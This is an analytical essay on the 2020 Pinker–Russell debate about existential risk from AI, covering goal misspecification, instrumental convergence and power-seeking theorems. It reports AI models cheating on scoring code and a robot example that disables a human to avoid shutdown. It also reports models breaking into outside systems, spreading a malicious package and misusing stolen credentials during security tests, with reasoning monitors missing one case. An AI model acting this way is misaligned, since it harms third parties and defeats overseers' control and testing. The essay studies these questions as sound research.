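# The 2020 debate between Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on existential risk from AI

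## The two speakers, their earlier dispute and their views of machine intelligence

On 15 June 2020 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released a podcast conversation of nearly two hours between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, hosted by Lucas Perry. *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020) is the institute's edited transcript. For the first seventy minutes they discuss the history of AI, how machines and people think, and what AI might do for society, and they mostly agree. They disagree in the last forty minutes or so, when they discuss existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

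Pinker is a professor of psychology at Harvard who studies language, visual cognition and social relations. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that human life has been getting better and, in a chapter on existential threats, dismisses the one from AI. Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley who wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that researchers have been building AI on the wrong plan, and that this mistake grows more dangerous as the machines improve.

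Russell calls that plan the "standard model", in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. An objective is whatever the designers build or train the system to achieve. Russell traced the idea back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and not about ends. He also found it in several modern fields. Control theorists take a cost function as given, and statisticians a loss function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice requires only that preferences be consistent. None of these theories covers where the goal comes from. Russell's main worry is goal misspecification, which happens when designers leave out or misstate something people care about.

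Both men accept that intelligence does not determine goals. Pinker credits the idea to David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions, meaning that reasoning can find a way to reach a goal but cannot choose the goal. Writers on AI risk call a version of this the orthogonality thesis, which Pinker considers a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's distinction. Pinker infers that an intelligent machine need not seek power. Russell is concerned that such a machine may not share people's goals either, and that its intelligence would then not protect anyone.

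### The dispute from 2014 to 2019

Pinker and Russell had been on opposite sides for more than five years. In November 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had recently published *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were in the news for their warnings about AI. That month, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked the whole topic in *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge. Lanier liked the algorithms, but he argued that talk of a coming machine mind worked like a religion and hid the millions of people, such as translators, whose unpaid examples made the systems run.

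Pinker and Russell both sent comments. Pinker made the Hume point and added a remark about "alpha-male psychology" that his critics have cited ever since. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI risk, replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). It welcomed Pinker's agreement on orthogonality and said that its own worry was about instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, which a system pursues because they help with almost any other goal. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), Russell held that a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" that AI will end the world is enough to justify concern, even without proof that it will.

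The AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% of them, including Russell, chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni treated anything that distant as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that experts saw no threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats. In a survey by Bostrom that did ask, more than half of the highly cited researchers who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell and Dafoe added that a risk more than 25 years away is still a risk, as with climate change.

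In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker named Russell among AI experts "publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. He also borrowed Russell's remark that civil engineers do not talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building bridges means. Émile Torres, who writes on existential threats and then published as Phil Torres, objected in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (2019) that Russell was one of the most prominent people warning about that risk. Russell told Torres by email that he had seen Pinker's passage and that it was "an incorrect characterization".

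Pinker replied the same month on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog. He noted that Russell, in the article at issue, had also given reasons for optimism and listed five ways people would manage the risks. He then accused Russell of a "two-step" that involved imagining an outlandish machine without obvious safeguards, then announcing that machines must have safeguards. Pinker said nobody would build such a machine, so the warning was pointless.

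Pinker's reply fails as a defence of the list, because the list was about what Russell believed and Pinker answered with what he thought Russell's premises implied. The reply works much better as an argument about AI, and Pinker repeated it nearly unchanged in the 2020 conversation.

### What they agreed on about deep learning

Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large numbers of examples. By 2020 it had transformed speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation. Both speakers thought AI researchers had become overly enthusiastic about it.

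Russell complained that these systems "don't know things". He said that no network could read a book and then use it to design a radio telescope, and that a plain network could not state a general rule. In the board game Go, roughly speaking, a group of stones surrounded by the enemy is dead anywhere on the board. A programmer can write that rule once, with a loop, but a plain network cannot express "for every square", so it has to learn the rule separately for each of the board's 361 points. Convolutional networks avoid this problem because their designers copy the same weights across the whole input, which Russell called "a kind of cheating".

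A neural network also needs thousands or millions of pictures to learn to recognize a giraffe, while a child can recognize giraffes for life after seeing one crude drawing. Russell thought that learning to act in the world by mapping a lifetime of perception directly onto the next action would take more data than the universe contains.

In the late 1980s and 1990s, Pinker, Gary Marcus, Alan Prince and others had argued that neural networks that only associate features with features could not properly handle even English plurals and past tenses. In the 2020 debate, Pinker said that deep learning had in some ways already reached its limits. He gave the example of a search for music players *without* a camera, which returned music players with discussions of their cameras.

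He argued that deep learning lacks the training examples it would need to solve hard problems such as curing cancer or ending the Middle East conflict. For cancer, he said, "we would have to train it with 60 million other diseases and their cures", which do not exist. Russell was just as dismissive of people who expected to pass human intelligence by making the networks a thousand times larger. When he heard talk of adding "another three orders of magnitude", he said, "I just smile". He expected progress to continue for perhaps another decade and then stall, unless researchers brought back the older methods of reasoning with symbols and probabilities.

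The wall did not come, because the training task changed and Pinker's arithmetic no longer applied. He had pictured supervised learning, in which a system sees solved cases of the very problem it will face. Less than three weeks before the episode's release, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a large language model. Such models train by predicting the next piece of text, so every word in the training material serves as an example and nobody has to label anything. The same material covers medicine, statistics and chemistry, so the model trains on all of them together.

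Russell was more accurate. He was right that nobody can learn from one example without a great deal of prior knowledge. He also suggested, on behalf of the deep-learning camp, that a giant network might build up internal features over years of perception that would make the next concept easy to learn, and he granted that there was "probably some truth in that". Training on text later did something similar. He correctly predicted that machines would understand language, at least in a simplified sense, within the decade. But he expected the advance to come from combining deep learning with symbolic and probabilistic methods, and it came mostly from the networks he thought inadequate.

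By 2022 the evidence was public, but the two sides had hardly changed their views. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated the matter with Pinker by email and on his blog. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson wrote that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and his own side by its abilities. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reproduces a comment in which Aaronson says that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought that computing power was useless without a research effort that might take centuries. The error of 2020 was therefore common among well-informed people.

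The hardest test so far came in November 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Alpöge steered the search (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026), and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No readable version exists yet. His attempt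 at one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, 2026).

There were no 60 million other Riemann hypotheses to train on. Pinker's argument is wrong as a general limit on what trained networks can do, and Russell was wrong to smile in agreement. Lean is as symbolic as anything in classical AI, which gives them a partial defence, but its symbols serve as a notation for the proof and a checker outside the model. That is far from the built-in symbolic machinery that Pinker thought intelligence requires. A better defence of Pinker is that a mathematical proof can be checked exactly, while nothing comparable exists for a peace settlement, and testing a cancer drug takes years of trials.

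### Whether "superintelligence" means anything

For Russell's argument, superintelligence means AI that makes better decisions than humans across practically all domains. Pinker was not sure the word meant anything. He said that in many discussions one could replace it with "magic" or "miracle" and the sentence would read the same, because people imagine a solved problem and then assume a machine with the power to solve it. He also denied that intelligence is a single quantity, with a person having more of it than a squirrel and a future machine having more still.

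Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), which Pinker adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, gives the fuller version of his view. It describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with its own knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. It argues that a faster processor does not help much, because knowledge comes from proposing explanations and testing them against the world. Pinker called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "barely coherent" and said that as far as he knew nobody had a project to build it, partly because it would be commercially dubious. The claim that there were no such projects was false when he made it. Torres cites a count by the risk researcher Seth Baum of at least 45, one of them at Harvard.

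Russell immediately gave up the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. He said that chimpanzees beat people at remembering strings of digits, but that it still makes sense to call people more intelligent than chimpanzees, broadly speaking. His own technical definition doesn't rank all minds on one scale either. In *Defining Intelligence*, he describes the ideal to aim for as the best program for a particular machine in a particular class of environments, given that the machine can only compute so much before the world changes.

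What he offered in place of a scale was a procedure. Take a task where machines already decide better than any human, list the restrictions that make it easy, and relax them one at a time. Go was his example:

- A Go player sees the whole board. In the world much of what matters is hidden, and one has to infer it over time.
- The rules of Go are known in advance. Most of the world's rules have to be learned along the way.
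- A player has a couple of hundred legal moves. A person has about 600 muscles and can, physically, trigger each of them some ten times a second.
- A game lasts a couple of hundred moves. People make plans that run for years.

The last two multiply. Six hundred muscles at ten signals a second make 6,000 elementary actions a second, or about 190 billion a year, so a plan passes a trillion of them in a little over five years. People plan in much larger units, such as "do a PhD", and Russell regarded the ability to form such units as one of the major abilities AI still lacked. He argued that AI researchers try to remove whole kinds of restriction, rather than just moving from Go to slightly different board games, and that a system free of all these restrictions would make superhuman decisions in the real world.

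Russell claimed only that such a machine was "conceivable", and the argument supports about that much. It gives "superintelligence" a concrete meaning that "magic" lacks, because each item on the list is a recognizable research problem. It does not show that a machine would keep its advantage if all the restrictions were removed at once.

Pinker gave his best reply on this subject late in the conversation. Russell had argued that testing could never give much confidence in a very powerful system, since the tester would have to simulate the whole world and everything the system might do in it. Pinker answered that the same complexity would also make superintelligence hard to build. A machine could not foresee the chaotic reactions of billions of people, and it would have to learn about the physical world through experiments, which take time however intelligent the machine is.

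Russell granted that some feats people ascribe to superintelligence are nonsense, such as predicting a person's words to the millisecond a century ahead. He denied that this removes the problem, and he seems right, because a tester has to rule out every harmful course of action, while the machine has to find only one that works. People who lose to a Go program cannot foresee its moves, and the program can win without foreseeing all of theirs. Only the point about experiments still holds, because the need to run them limits how fast a machine could learn and in which fields.

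Formal mathematics resembles Go in two of the respects on Russell's list, since nothing is hidden and the rules are known. In the other two it is far larger than any game, because it has no fixed set of moves and the Riemann proof took 17 million lines. The 2026 result therefore shows that machines can handle enormous scope and length. It is much weaker evidence that they can handle hidden information and unknown rules, where Pinker's reply is strongest.

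Pinker has held up better on whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. The Riemann result supports his view that it cannot. Alpöge and Claude produced a proof that a computer can check, but nobody has yet turned it into one that a mathematician can read. Finding an argument and explaining it are different abilities, and a single number would hide the gap between them. But this does not support everything Pinker wanted to conclude from it. Russell's argument never depended on a single scale, and a machine with such uneven abilities could still be far better than people at planning, persuasion or research.

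### Timelines

Russell said most experts expected superintelligence around the middle of the century, with researchers in China saying 20 years and those in the United States and Europe more like 40. He was more conservative: "I would be reasonably confident saying by the end of this century." He thought major breakthroughs had to come first. These dates were close to those in an older survey that MIRI had cited, in which the most-cited living AI scientists gave a median 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050.

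Russell's "by the end of this century" is an outer limit, so an early arrival would not refute it. But he meant it as a later date than his colleagues gave, and the Riemann proof, only six years after he spoke, suggests that he was wrong to pick a later one. Pinker named no year. He had said earlier in the conversation that even the best forecasters do little better than chance beyond about five years, which was a good reason to distrust confident dates for superintelligence and, equally, his own confidence that such a machine was "unlikely to exist".

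## Whether an AI would be given the wrong goal

Pinker's main argument about safety, which does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, concerns scenarios from writers on AI risk in which a machine does enormous harm while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. In the best known, which Bostrom popularized, someone tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts all available matter into paperclips, including human bodies. In another, from Russell's book, a machine with the goal of curing cancer gives everyone tumors so that it can experiment on them. In a third, a machine that controls the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody gave it the goal of not drowning people. Pinker said he had at first taken the famous examples for spoofs.

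### Why Pinker thinks the scenarios refute themselves

Pinker argued that such a disaster needs several unlikely things to happen together. Engineers would have to give the machine only one goal and hand it control of the whole planet's infrastructure without testing how it behaved. The machine would have to be clever enough to defeat every attempt to stop it, yet too stupid to weigh the side effects. He called the stories "self-refuting" because they assume that the engineers and the machine are each both brilliant and idiotic.

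Pinker pointed out that even stupid artifacts serve several goals. Nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, and cars also have brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He had gone further in *Popular Science*, arguing that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and to work out what a speaker means in context. He wrote that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy like *Get Smart*. In a 2019 letter on *Why Evolution Is True*, he wrote that a machine that pursues only one goal is not intelligent.

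Pinker again cited Russell for support, quoting his remark about bridges that don't fall down. Pinker said it came from an interview, most likely *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), which Russell gave to the journal *Science*. Pinker took the remark to mean that safety is already part of engineering, so AI that avoids idiotic disasters is just AI. Russell can hardly have meant that, because he was describing how AI research ought to work. The *Science* interview presents him as a researcher speaking up about where AI may lead. In the same year, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) asked him about his view that the field should aim for AI "provably aligned" with human values, which he would have had no reason to urge if the field already had that goal.

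Pinker argues that careful engineers would not give an AI the wrong goal, and that an intelligent AI would understand what they meant and do it. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. Even careful engineers may be unable to write down everything they want, and a machine may understand what they want but still pursue the goal they wrote down.

### Why adding more goals does not help

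Russell replied that the paperclip story is a thought experiment, and that Bostrom does not consider it one of the more likely ways for humanity to end. The story is meant to show that people are bad at predicting the consequences of a goal that sounds innocuous. In MIT Technology Review, Russell and Dafoe had traced this problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who stated it in 1960.

Russell also objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine behaves as people would wish. No intelligent machine is dangerous under that definition, but the definition doesn't help anyone build one. Russell therefore used the word "superoptimizer" for a very capable machine with a fixed objective. Pinker agreed that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but said such a machine was obviously unintelligent. Russell seems right to object to this usage, because a chess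 program pursues only checkmate and can still beat any human player.

Russell then argued that the number of goals makes no difference. Suppose a car designer cares about speed, safety and clean exhaust. To choose between two designs, the designer has to decide how much speed to give up for a given gain in safety. Settling all such trade-offs puts every possible design in a single order from worst to best, and a machine that picks the top one has, in effect, one goal. Researchers have studied these trade-offs for more than 50 years as multi-attribute utility theory, and Russell said that Uber's software makes them when it plans a trip to the airport. He called the question of one goal or several "a complete red herring". The important question is whether the machine ranks possible futures as people would.

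Russell thought people would never manage to give an AI a complete objective. An objective with a thousand terms would probably still lack a million others. Psychologists and development experts have listed what people value, but their lists cover things people already argue about, such as whether to spend money on schools or hospitals. They leave out the color of the sky because nobody is proposing to change it, but a lot of people would be very upset if a machine turned it "orange with pink stripes". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also starts from the premise that designers cannot specify an AI system's objective completely and correctly. A human employee has interests that may conflict with the employer's. An AI system has only the objective its designers program, but conflict still arises because of what they leave out or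 get wrong.

Pinker repeatedly answered that the scare stories all involve a single goal. They do, but Russell's argument applies to a list of goals of any length. Pinker's example of the car even supports Russell's argument. American cars got catalytic converters only in the mid-1970s, after decades of smog, and the converters do nothing about carbon dioxide. Designers learned what they had left out from the damage it caused, and they could fix it because the damage built up slowly and they could change the next model.

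Russell compared the stories to arguments in moral philosophy, where nobody calls G. E. Moore a naive idiot for objecting to the idea that the good is whatever maximizes pleasure. When a critic finds a case where a proposed definition goes wrong, people better understand what they meant by "happy". Pinker asked whether AI researchers needed a warning against telling a machine to maximize happiness. Russell invited him to write out the correct objective in his next paper, so that Bostrom and others could look for the ways it would fail. Pinker didn't take up the offer, and said instead that engineers should build tools for specific problems and not give any system a general goal to pursue by any means. That is a better answer than the one about single goals, but it is advice about what to build, and people may not follow it.

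### What an optimizer does to the things nobody mentioned

Russell said that if something is left out of an optimizer's goals, the optimizer will typically push it to an extreme rather than leave it alone, because doing so helps achieve the goals that were included.

Suppose, for example, that people have ten units of a resource to divide among three things, *a*, *b* and *c*, and value the result at √*a* + √*b* + √*c*. The square roots mean that each extra unit of a thing adds less value than the one before, so the best division is an even one, with 3⅓ units each, worth 5.48. Starting from that division, an optimizer whose objective is only √*a* + √*b* gains nothing from the units in *c*, so it moves them all equally to *a* and *b* and ends at 5, 5 and 0. Its score rises from 3.65 to 4.47, while the value to people falls from 5.48 to 4.47.

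Losing less than a fifth of the value is no catastrophe, and the loss here cannot grow, because *c* stops at zero. But if *c* is something people can't do without, like air, the square roots should be replaced with logarithms, which fall without limit as the amount approaches zero. The optimizer still heads for 5, 5 and 0. Cutting *c* from 0.001 units to 0.0001 raises its score by less than 0.0002 and lowers the value to people by 2.3. The next tenfold cut lowers that value by another 2.3 and raises the score by even less.

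Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), working at the Berkeley center that Russell founded, proved general versions of both results in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the machine settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still trade a little of an omitted attribute for a little more of one in its objective, so the state would not be final.

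That result alone does not imply a disaster, as the square roots show. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss grows past any bound, whichever attributes the designers choose to mention:

- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or worse than any level one cares to name.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough for things to become that bad.

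The proofs also assume that the objective never changes, that the machine keeps optimizing as far as it can, and that everything people care about competes for the same resources. They therefore establish where an unchecked process would end, but not that a real machine, with limited power and people watching it, would reach that point.

The rest of the paper is more encouraging for Pinker. If the machine holds every unmentioned attribute constant, each gain in its score is a real gain, though it is hard to make a machine preserve many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective to cover whatever they care about most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this improves outcomes, up to a point, if the machine does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not hinder the revisions. This is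 close to Pinker's picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a technology and constantly adjust it. The mathematics therefore favors a correctable objective over a fixed one, and Russell also wants correctability from his proposed machines, which are uncertain of their objective.

### Two cases that Russell said had already happened

Russell's best evidence about engineers was his account of an online exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun said that only a very stupid person would give a powerful system the wrong goal and then release it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like optimizing click-through, which is choosing what to show people by how likely they are to click on it. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago. When Russell asked why, LeCun answered, "Oh, because it was the incorrect objective."

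The story, as Russell tells it, is a strong reply to the claim that competent people do not make this mistake, because competent people at Facebook made it in a system that billions of people used. But Facebook also noticed the mistake and changed the objective, and no algorithm prevented the change.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement into the objective. At first the system makes things better overall, and a company that tried it for a short time would see only this improvement. Then the gains level off, and eventually people are worse off than when it started. The same happens if the designer chooses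 any other two attributes.

Russell's other example came from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who suggested viewing the fossil-fuel industry as an AI system. In this view, its objective is something like a discounted stream of quarterly profits, the people inside it are parts of the algorithm, and it ignores the harm it does to everyone else. Russell said that people had pointed out the danger a hundred years ago and that the industry had "outwitted" the human race.

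Pinker's "simpler explanation" was that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. He is right that this needs no superintelligent entity, since the industry didn't have to outwit customers to sell them fuel they wanted. But damage that nobody pays for is what Russell meant by something missing from the objective. The case is good evidence that leaving a harm out of an objective can do damage on a global scale, but poor evidence that people would lose control of a machine.

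### Whether machines understand what people mean

Pinker's claim about machines has held up better than his claim about engineers. Current language models do not suggest giving people tumors when asked to help cure cancer. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued that this weakens the older case for worry, because much of that case rested on the difficulty of spelling out human values, and GPT-4 could already judge everyday outcomes about as well as a sensible person and roughly rank possible futures on request. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a smart machine to understand human values but doubted that it would act on them.

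Russell's position was closer to Pinker's than it seemed in the debate. On Edge, he had complained that AI researchers blame bad results on the objective rather than the system, although we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how to get it. He and Pinker both thought a properly intelligent machine would also learn what is desirable, but Pinker thought this ability came with intelligence, while Russell thought AI researchers had left it out.

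The evidence on reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, favors Russell. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks where it could see the scoring code. For instance, it found and submitted the answer that the scoring program had already computed. On a larger set of software tasks where it could not see the scoring code, the rate was under 1%. METR also asked the model ten times whether such behavior matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. These were coding exercises and nobody came to harm, but they show that a model can understand what people want and still pursue the score instead.

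Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, gave a more careful version of Pinker's objection on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2020, a few weeks after the debate. In the classic arguments, he said, engineers build a very capable mind and then put a goal into it. In machine learning, the same training shapes both the system's abilities and its goals. Developers would therefore tend to see bad goals while the system was still weak, and would have to fix them to get anything useful out of it. This fits o3 quite well, since METR caught the cheating, but the argument only works if tests reveal the bad behavior.

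### Whether testing would catch the mistake

Pinker said engineers should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell replied that they cannot do this reliably even with ordinary products. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications, he said, and still missed a flaw in the circuit. (The famous Pentium flaw of 1994 was in division, but his point is the same.) Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have found it. Verifying a powerful AI system is harder because it requires verifying how the system's actions change the world, which control theorists can do only for very simple cases.

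Events in 2026 provided real evidence on the argument about testing. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during security exercises that the company regularly runs before releasing a model. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and none of the prompts said which systems were off limits. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. This is close to the scenario Pinker thought absurd, in which a machine keeps pursuing one narrow goal and nobody has told it about an important limit.

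Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), largely accepted that explanation and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The later assessment withdrew that explanation. Researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized in its reasoning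 that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Nobody had thought to test a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Russell's problem of the incomplete list therefore applies to tests as well. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested.

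Some of the evidence supports Pinker's side. The models never pursued anything beyond the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. It believes none of this would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and its new live monitors, which can block an action as the model attempts it, reliably catch such behavior. But its new monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify everything as a simulation. The configuration mistake also can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there too.

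The damage was limited, and the company found the faults and began correcting them, much as Pinker would expect engineers to do. But his argument depends on testing coming before the harm, and in these cases the harm happened during the tests.

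## Whether an AI would seek power

In the paperclip and cancer stories, the machine does harm as a side effect. Pinker also answered people who fear that an intelligent machine would set out to take power. On this subject, the speakers kept confusing two claims: that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gain resources and stay switched on. Pinker has a good case against the first claim, but Russell never believed it. They disagreed about what having a goal would lead a machine to do.

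### Intelligence and dominance

Some people argue from history that AI would take over. Humans wiped out the dodo and European conquerors subjugated other peoples, so a smarter machine would do the same to us. Pinker replied that this "confuses intelligence with dominance". In his view, the two occur together in *Homo sapiens* because natural selection produced both, in a long competition for scarce resources and mates. Engineers, by contrast, build machines for their own purposes, and nothing forces them to add an urge to win.

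Pinker made the same point in his 2014 remark about "alpha-male psychology", reproduced in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016). He granted for the sake of argument that superhuman robots exist and asked why they would want to depose their masters. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) added that despots and serial killers come from selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one kind of primate. He found it telling that few prophets of AI imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

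Selection could in principle reunite intelligence with the desire for power, since companies compete and copy the systems that do well. *The Selfish Machine* compares this to domestication. Breeders choose docile dogs, and developers can choose obedient software, so competition need not favor selfish systems while people do the choosing. Pinker's argument does not seem to extend to systems that copied themselves without supervision.

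Russell agreed that the danger did not come from "any will to dominance". He said he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed AI would have one, and he called the idea a straw man. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had made a similar complaint. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), he recalls explaining instrumental goals on a panel in Brussels in October 2017, only for Pinker to make an argument minutes later that the explanation had already answered.

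Pinker had addressed instrumental goals by 2020, but he later returned to the easier question of whether engineers would build an AI to seek power. In March 2023 the political writer Richard Hanania published an email exchange in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, in which Pinker said that only a clueless engineer would think it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximizing its power. He may be right about engineers, but no engineer needs to program an instrumental goal, because the machine can derive it from whatever goal it already has.

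### The phone and the bee

As Pinker stated the instrumental argument, a system can't achieve its goal if it doesn't exist, so it has to maximize its own survival "at all costs". He called this fallacious and gave two counterexamples in the Future of Life Institute conversation. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down. A honeybee will sting someone even though it dies when its barbed stinger tears loose.

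The iPhone is a poor example because it does not plan. It never compares a future in which it is dry with one in which it is wet, so an argument about what planners have reason to do doesn't apply to it. Pinker made a better point next when he said that someone could program a phone to whine and refuse orders as its power ran low, but "We wouldn't buy one." Customers do reject products that visibly resist them, but they have less influence over resistance that appears only when a machine is capable enough, or in an unusual enough situation, to try it.

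The bee fits the instrumental account. As Pinker said, evolution programmed it to protect the colony, and it gives up its life when that helps the colony. A machine whose only goal was its task would likewise sacrifice or protect itself, depending on which better served the task. The bee is a counterexample to "survival at all costs", but that phrase comes from Pinker's version of the argument, and Russell's argument does not depend on it.

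### Fetching the coffee

Russell took the argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who published it in 2008 in *The Basic AI Drives*. Russell said that a superoptimizer given any finite list of goals will try to get more computing power and other resources, because these help with whatever is on the list. His slogan "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" applies the same reasoning to staying switched on, which also helps with any goal.

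Russell had defended the slogan the year before in a Facebook thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an essay in *Scientific American* that made much the same case about dominance as Pinker. Russell answered with a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

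Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human intervenes. Leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses it. It would do the same if the chance were smaller, because nothing in its objective counts against pressing. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred and no survival instinct.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. In this example, his objection holds if pressing the button adds more than a 1% chance of losing the coffee. LeCun preferred to build a safeguard into the objective. If the objective subtracts 100 for disabling a human, pressing the button scores −99 and the robot won't do it. He also said that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once the coffee arrived, that designers could add new terms to the objective when something went wrong, and that a specialized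 machine built to stop a rogue one would beat it "every time".

Russell's toy problem shows that a robot can resist being switched off without anyone building in a survival instinct. It does not show that a real robot would attack anyone, because attacking carries no penalty in the world Russell chose. LeCun's safeguard works against the harm it names, but the robot could lock the human out of the room instead, and designers would need an endless list of safeguards. Adding terms to the robot's objective later is a better idea, but it requires the robot to accept the change. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has the same reason to avoid being given a new goal as to avoid being switched off, since the coffee doesn't arrive in either case.

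The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the two sides might have different standards. LeCun and Zador would perhaps settle for a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining existential risk.

### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle mathematically whether an AI would seek power. The introduction to a later revision cites the Pinker–Russell conversation as one example of people suggesting that fears of power-seeking AI come from treating machines as human.

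One formal definition of power models the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. An objective assigns a number to each state. The power of a state is roughly the score that a perfect planner could expect from there on, averaged over many possible objectives. If the numbers are random between 0 and 1, a machine stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while a machine that can pick either of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, because it takes the higher of two numbers.

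The result about shutdown comes from counting possible objectives. If a machine can end up off, in state A or in state B, and its objective depends only on where it ends up, there are six ways to rank the three outcomes from best to worst. Being off comes first in two of them, so under the other four the machine does better by avoiding shutdown. With 1,000 alternatives, being off comes first in only one ranking in 1,001. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result and applied it to Pac-Man. Running into a ghost leads only to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open, so most objectives favor staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's actual scoring.

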